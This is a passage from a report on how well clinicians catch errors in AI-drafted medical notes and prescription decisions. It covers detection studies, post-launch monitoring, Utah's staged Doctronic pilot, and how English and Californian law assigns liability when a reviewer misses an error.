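Six months after the GPs' practices start using the scribe, the company runs the study again. It should recruit different GPs from the same practices, because the first group knows about the planted errors and will be looking for them. If the first group caught 90% of wrong doses and the second catches 60%, the risk file should use 60%.

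The study would still slightly overstate how well reviewers detect errors, because one draft in eight would contain a serious error, which is probably more than in practice. To estimate by how much, the company could give an additional group one planted error in every two sessions. This group would need many more sessions to reach the same precision, so its results could show only whether detection falls sharply when errors are rarer.

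The evidence so far suggests that few products would pass if the required detection rate were 95%. The study would still be worth paying for. A company that found a detection rate of 40% could no longer assume 95%, but it could enter 40% in its risk file and add other controls until the remaining risk was acceptable. It could also compare two screen designs and keep the one that helped GPs catch more errors.

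### Monitoring review after launch

A study describes one version of a product at one time, so the manufacturer also needs to track what happens afterwards. The MHRA's report suggests review time and edit depth (how much the clinician changes) as possible indirect signs of engagement. A third method is for someone other than the signing clinician to check a sample of signed notes.

Review time is most useful as evidence when it is very short. A note of 180 words takes about 45 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it after three seconds has not read it. A long review time proves little, because the doctor may have left the note open while she answered the telephone. The average is a poor measure because it can hide unread notes. If doctors sign half of the notes at once and leave the other half open for two minutes, the average is one minute, which looks long enough to read a note. A better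 measure is the share of notes signed faster than anyone could read them, although doctors who know about it can defeat it by waiting before they sign.

Edit depth is harder to interpret. NHS England collected it through a dashboard in a project related to Safe Summarisation. According to its case study, a falling average could mean that tired users were accepting too much or that the summaries had improved, while a rise could mean that the software had got worse. The dashboard picked up a change to the model that users disliked, but NHS England says the two explanations for a fall need further study.

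A manufacturer could separate the explanations by having auditors count the errors in a sample of unreviewed drafts over the same period.

| Edit depth | Errors in unreviewed drafts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | The drafts have improved |
| Falls | Stay level | Clinicians are checking less |
| Rises | Rise | The software has got worse |
| Rises | Stay level | Clinicians are checking more, or changing more of the style |

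The first row can still conceal a problem. Even if clinicians edit less because the drafts are better, they may also have stopped looking for the errors that remain.

Ratings cannot replace edit records. Safe Summarisation's developers discussed asking users to score each summary from one to five, but decided that scores alone could not reveal over-reliance. Edit records can identify individual clinicians, however, and NHS England had not resolved how to share such data between hospitals.

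Sampled re-review comes closest to measuring missed errors in real work. A second clinician compares signed notes with the recordings and counts the errors the first clinician missed. The sample should be random. TORTUS's Secure Reports feature lets an administrator view notes that score badly on automated quality measures. This is a good way to find faults in the software, but notes chosen for their low scores can't provide an error rate for all notes. TORTUS also keeps this material for at most 14 days, so the re-review has to be prompt.

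The second clinician will also miss errors, which can make the doctors' review look much more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors, and the doctors correct 15 of them. The second clinician can easily find those 15 by comparing the drafts with the signed notes. If she finds only 30% of the 35 errors that remain, she will count about 25 errors in total. She will then report that the doctors caught about 60% of the errors, when they caught 30%.

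The hospital can reduce this bias by measuring the second reviewer too, using errors planted in copies of notes that never enter the record. It can also give her a list of questions to answer from the source before she opens the note. NHS England's clinicians wrote 49 such questions to test whether summaries had captured the important facts. Their system has a language model answer each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary. A person using the same method could more easily notice an omission, because she would be looking for a fact that the note doesn't mention.

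### Withdrawing review in stages

Some companies want to gather evidence about review so that they can eventually do without it. DeepX Health makes software that analyses images of skin lesions and suggests a diagnosis or referral. In one version of the service, a clinician confirms the suggestion before anyone acts on it. DeepX used the Airlock to ask whether it could reduce or remove this step under a predetermined change control plan. Under such a plan, a manufacturer agrees future changes with its approved body in advance and can then make them without a full reassessment.

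DeepX said that removing clinician review could be a small change to the workflow, since the model would stay the same. Workshop participants thought that reducing oversight was more likely than not to be a significant change, but they did not settle whether a plan could cover it. They discussed the proposal using slides and illustrative data, without a working system. The MHRA notes in its report that such a change may alter a device's risk, and even its class, without changing the model.

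The participants had the better argument. If a clinician catches four errors in ten, removing the clinician increases the number that reach patients by two thirds. The patients may also be different. Participants noted that the images used to train such software often come from people whom clinicians have already selected, while a pharmacy sees a different mix. Results from a supervised hospital service are therefore a weak guide to an unsupervised pharmacy service.

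Britain may create a more formal route. In September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended staged authorisation for new AI models, according to the government's press release. A staged system could make each reduction in review depend on results from the previous stage. This would work only if the regulator specified in advance which results it required, including how many errors reviewers caught and how many reached patients.

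Utah is already trying staged withdrawal with prescriptions, in a pilot with the company Doctronic that covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. According to Medical Economics (2026), a chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and the software decides whether a renewal seems appropriate. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

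Utah's Doctronic pilot has three phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* confirms that a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first phase. Published accounts disagree about when that phase ends and what follows.

| Account | Review before the prescription goes out | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) | First 250 patients | — |
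| Healthesystems | First 250 patients | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after the event |
| Medical Economics | First 250 renewals in each drug class | — |
| Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* | All cases in Phase 1 | 10% of cases in Phase 2, then random samples |

These differences affect how much the pilot can prove. If 250 patients each renew one drug, the reviewers see an average of 1.3 patients per drug, which is almost no evidence about any one drug. Requiring 250 renewals in each class would provide much stronger evidence. The rule for Phase 2 matters just as much, because if ten of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time.

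Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare, so doctors were reviewing every case. The company's figures for the first five months look encouraging. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The state has received no reports of serious safety incidents.

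The rise from 91% to 97% is less impressive than it looks because, on this account, the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had not approved. A second opinion could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor could agree with the software's decision to renew even though it was wrong. Utah has begun an independent review.

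When the software declined to renew a prescription, physicians judged it too cautious in 31% of cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That may well help patients who need their tablets, but the agreement figures apply to the more cautious version, and the company would need new figures after the change.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it went live, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI have further pilots, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have decided to sign on.

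Utah could ask for two additions to Phase 1 before it lets prescriptions go out without prior review. Some physicians could decide on each renewal from the patient's full record before they see the software's recommendation. Doctronic could also insert fictional requests in which the software recommends a dangerous renewal, and block the prescription whatever the physician decides. If physicians approved most of these fictional requests, their 91% agreement with the real recommendations would be poor evidence that the software was ready to be used without prior review.

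## Who answers when the reviewer misses an error?

In England, the hospital usually answers for an error that a reviewer misses. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, considers claims against the treating organisation "far more likely" than claims against the software's developer. Naming a clinician as the final check makes a claim against the developer harder, because the developer can blame the harm on a careless review. NHS doctors seldom pay damages themselves, but they may face a complaint or a professional investigation.

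### One line in a discharge summary

Suppose the woman with aching shoulders later goes into hospital with another bleeding ulcer. The doctors stop the ibuprofen she has been taking for pain and record this on her drug chart. Software then drafts her discharge summary and lists ibuprofen among the medicines to continue, because it took the list from her admission notes. A resident doctor corrects the date of the follow-up appointment, overlooks the ibuprofen and signs. The GP practice renews the prescription based on the summary, and six weeks later she bleeds again and needs surgery.

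This software is probably not a medical device under the MHRA's guidance, but the doctor and the hospital owe the patient the same duty of care either way.

### The doctor and the hospital in English law

The patient has to prove that someone breached a duty of care and that the breach caused her injury. English courts apply the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, and consider whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Since the Bolitho case in 1997, a court can reject that opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis.

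The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Its main conclusion is that existing English law can resolve most disputes about AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not law, though judges have adopted earlier ones.

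The law firm Clyde & Co's analysis, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), applies the taskforce's statement to clinical negligence. A doctor who fails to oversee the software's output properly risks a finding of negligence. If she doesn't understand the tool well enough, a claimant can argue that she could not have used it with reasonable care.

The resident would have a weak defence here in arguing that missing an error is normal, even though physicians in an experiment missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts. The court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable doctor should do before signing, which probably includes comparing the medicines list with the drug chart. Even if many doctors skip that step, the court can find their practice illogical.

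A clinician's defence is stronger when a careful reviewer could not have found the error. For example, a doctor who was not in the room could not have found a misheard dose that appears in both the transcript and the draft. Clyde & Co expects defendants in such cases to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, so nobody breached a duty and the claim fails. If that argument succeeds, the injured patient has no negligence claim against the clinician.

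An NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence. It also has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains responsible for their care even when it gives part of the work to someone else. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective, and that it must choose suitable tools and train its staff. The trust's duty is to take reasonable care, not to guarantee a correct summary. But the patient could argue that the trust itself was careless if it gave residents three minutes to check a week of records, even if the resident did her best in that time.

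The patient must also show that a proper review would probably have prevented the bleed. That is fairly easy here, because the drug chart recorded the decision to stop ibuprofen. The GP practice might share liability if it should have questioned the drug for someone just home after a bleeding ulcer. Causation is harder to prove when the dispute is about what the software would have produced if the doctor had used it properly, because it may be impossible to reproduce the output. NHS Resolution therefore advises organisations to record which version of a tool was in use and how clinicians considered its output.

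The trust is the legal defendant, and NHS Resolution meets the cost if the patient wins. A similar scheme covers GPs' NHS work, while doctors in private practice depend on their own insurance or indemnity. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, can investigate the resident regardless of who pays the patient.

### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

The trust may want the manufacturer to pay some or all of the damages. To recover that money under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, it has to show that the manufacturer is also liable to the patient.

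The maker of the discharge software can argue in its defence that it expected a doctor to examine every draft. This defence dates back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which Lord Atkin described a manufacturer's duty for goods that reach the consumer with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Later courts have considered whether a manufacturer could reasonably expect the examination to happen and to reveal the fault. Evidence that reviewers often miss errors could therefore weaken the defence, especially if the manufacturer knew of that evidence.

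The taskforce's statement also takes the view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm from its autonomous operation, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A required signature makes the discharge software formally less autonomous, even if residents sign most drafts without reading them. The company that supplied the underlying language model is even harder to hold liable, because the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.

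A contract offers the trust a more direct route. It can require the manufacturer to indemnify the trust, or reimburse it, for claims that result from faults in the software. But some suppliers use contracts to limit or exclude their responsibility, as the Medical Protection Society complained in the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). If the patient's damages were £200,000 and the contract capped the supplier's liability at £50,000, the NHS would bear at least £150,000 unless it had another claim against the supplier.

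A product liability claim would avoid the argument about carelessness, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took reasonable care. But the Act was written for physical goods. Clyde & Co thinks it might cover radiology equipment with embedded AI but not a chatbot, so the Act probably doesn't cover the discharge software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition of a product.

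Clinician review would still be relevant if the Act were extended to software, because courts consider a product's instructions and warnings when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer that told doctors to correct the software's drafts could argue that nobody is entitled to expect those drafts to be perfect. The patient could reply that the manufacturer knew doctors would miss many of the errors.

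Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) explains that a new EU directive expressly treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if it is at least probable and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. Companies cannot use contracts to exclude liability under the directive. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, so a patient in Belfast could have a claim against the manufacturer that a patient in Leeds would not.

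### The same error in California

In Los Angeles, the patient would also need expert evidence that the resident fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor. California bars most hospitals from employing doctors. If the hospital did not employ the resident, the patient would have to show that the resident appeared to be acting for the hospital, or that the hospital itself was negligent, to hold the hospital liable.

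Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer could therefore use that defence. But the section allows evidence that someone else was at fault, so the manufacturer could still blame the resident for signing.

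California courts have imposed strict liability for defective products since 1963, but lawyers still dispute whether software sold on its own is a product. The state's courts also let prescription drug makers meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A software maker could argue that it should get the same treatment because it told clinicians to check every draft.

California's rules on damages give the patient a stronger reason to sue the manufacturer than she would have in England. The state caps compensation for pain and suffering in negligence claims against health care providers, at $470,000 in 2026 for injuries that do not cause death. A software company is not normally a health care provider, so the cap would probably not protect it. Each defendant also pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If a jury held the doctor 70% responsible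 and the manufacturer 30%, the patient could collect no more than 30% of that compensation from the manufacturer. Both defendants would therefore have a financial reason to argue about how carefully the doctor reviewed the summary.

### The burden on doctors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop makes doctors the final guarantors of AI safety, a responsibility that used to belong to developers. They describe a case in which an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify and document her decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the software is right.

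Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers wrote about the burden on physicians in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, they called it "immense, almost superhuman", because doctors must accept the software's right advice and reject its wrong advice, often without knowing how it reached either. They cite research in which people consistently saw the physician as more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator. They want hospitals to provide checklists, track which uses of AI help patients, and let doctors practise in simulations.

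The dilemma is real for suggested diagnoses and treatments. The taskforce's statement raises the possibility that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an effective AI tool. The dilemma is much weaker for the discharge summary, since the resident would have run no legal risk by deleting ibuprofen from the list. Her difficulty was finding the error in the time she had. A law protecting doctors who override AI would help the endocrinologist but do almost nothing for the resident.

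Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) named the problem in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for faults that others were better placed to prevent. The Medical Protection Society, which indemnifies doctors against claims, funded the work. In its own report, the society warns that doctors could be "held wholly liable" for following a wrong suggestion. It has a financial interest in moving that liability elsewhere. Its warning overstates the personal cost for doctors in NHS hospitals, because the NHS pays the damages, but is more accurate for private practice.

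### What the National Commission recommended

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recognised the danger of liability sinks. According to Medical Protection, the Commission said that healthcare professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage.

The commission recommends that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants contracts to set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The commission also wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together to ensure that patients can get redress for substandard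 care. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

Medical Protection welcomed most of this but said it was disappointing that the commission did not specifically recommend updating product liability law. The complaint has merit, because a contract between a hospital and its supplier can decide who finally pays but does not normally give the patient a claim against the supplier. Its terms also depend on the buyer's bargaining power, and a small GP practice has little. The Law Commission's review may fill the gap, but in the meantime a manufacturer can still write a contract that requires the doctor to check the software's output and offers no indemnity.

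### The case for a named clinician

Patients benefit when someone is accountable to them. Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner and the commission's deputy chair, said patients want AI to support clinicians without replacing them, and want "clear accountability if things go wrong", according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. A clinician who can refuse to sign might also stop an error before it harms the patient, whereas a court can act only after the harm is done.

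Doctors have always answered for what they sign, including letters that other people drafted. If a signature meant less on generated text than on dictated text, the next doctor would have to find out how each summary was written before trusting it. The public doesn't seem to want less oversight either. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group considered the legal framework for liability insufficient or found significant gaps in it. Yet one of the main findings from the same exercise was that human oversight must remain.

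Suing the hospital is also more practical for the patient in Leeds, because it is in England, has her records and is backed by a public body. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, worries that AI will force injured people into complicated and costly claims against foreign software developers. A rule that made every patient claim against the manufacturer first could leave the Leeds patient worse off.

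These are good reasons to keep the clinician and the hospital answerable to the patient, but they don't justify letting the manufacturer avoid paying for its own errors. The hospital could compensate the patient promptly and then recover a fair share from the manufacturer, and the resident would still have a professional duty to read what she signed. A doctor's power to refuse also helps little if she lacks the time or the sources to discover that she should use it.

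### Does liability make reviewers more careful?

In theory, a hospital that has to pay for missed errors has a reason to give doctors time to find them. NHS Resolution applies this idea by charging trusts lower contributions if they have fewer and less costly claims.

Liability may be too weak an incentive to justify the cost of thorough checking. Suppose that fully checking a discharge summary takes ten extra minutes, that the doctor's time costs £60 an hour, and that these checks would catch 20 serious errors in 1,000 summaries. Suppose also that one such error in 100 causes an injury worth £100,000, and that one injured patient in ten makes a successful claim. These figures are invented and leave out legal costs.

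| For 1,000 discharge summaries | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the extra checking | £10,000 |
| Average harm to patients prevented | £20,000 |
| Average compensation avoided | £2,000 |

The checking is worth twice its cost, but a hospital that considered only its compensation bill would not pay for it. Most injured patients in this example never claim, perhaps because they don't know the summary was wrong. In practice, claims also tend to arrive years after the error, when the hospital may have replaced the software.

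Liability could have more effect on design. Suppose the manufacturer could prevent half of these errors with a £500 filter that compared the summary with the drug chart. If the manufacturer paid the compensation, the filter would save it £1,000 on average, so it would have a reason to add one. If the hospital paid, the manufacturer would have that reason only if hospitals would pay more for safer software, and they can't tell which software is safer without error rates.

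The evidence on whether liability improves care is discouraging, though it comes from outside AI. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between liability risk and the quality or outcomes of care. Such studies mostly compare stronger with weaker liability, so they cannot show what doctors would do with none. The cockpit experiment described earlier is closer to the reviewer's task. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors, but they did not face a lawsuit.

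Liability can even make review worse. The endocrinologist who fears a claim for delayed diagnosis has a reason to accept the software's warning against her own judgment. A hospital may also hesitate to measure how many errors its doctors miss, because a claimant could use a low detection rate to show that the hospital knew its safeguard was weak. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to monitor their tools and keep the records, which can help them defend a claim. This is sound advice if the hospital acts on what it finds, but a hospital that measured a detection rate of 30% and changed nothing would have given the patient strong evidence against it.
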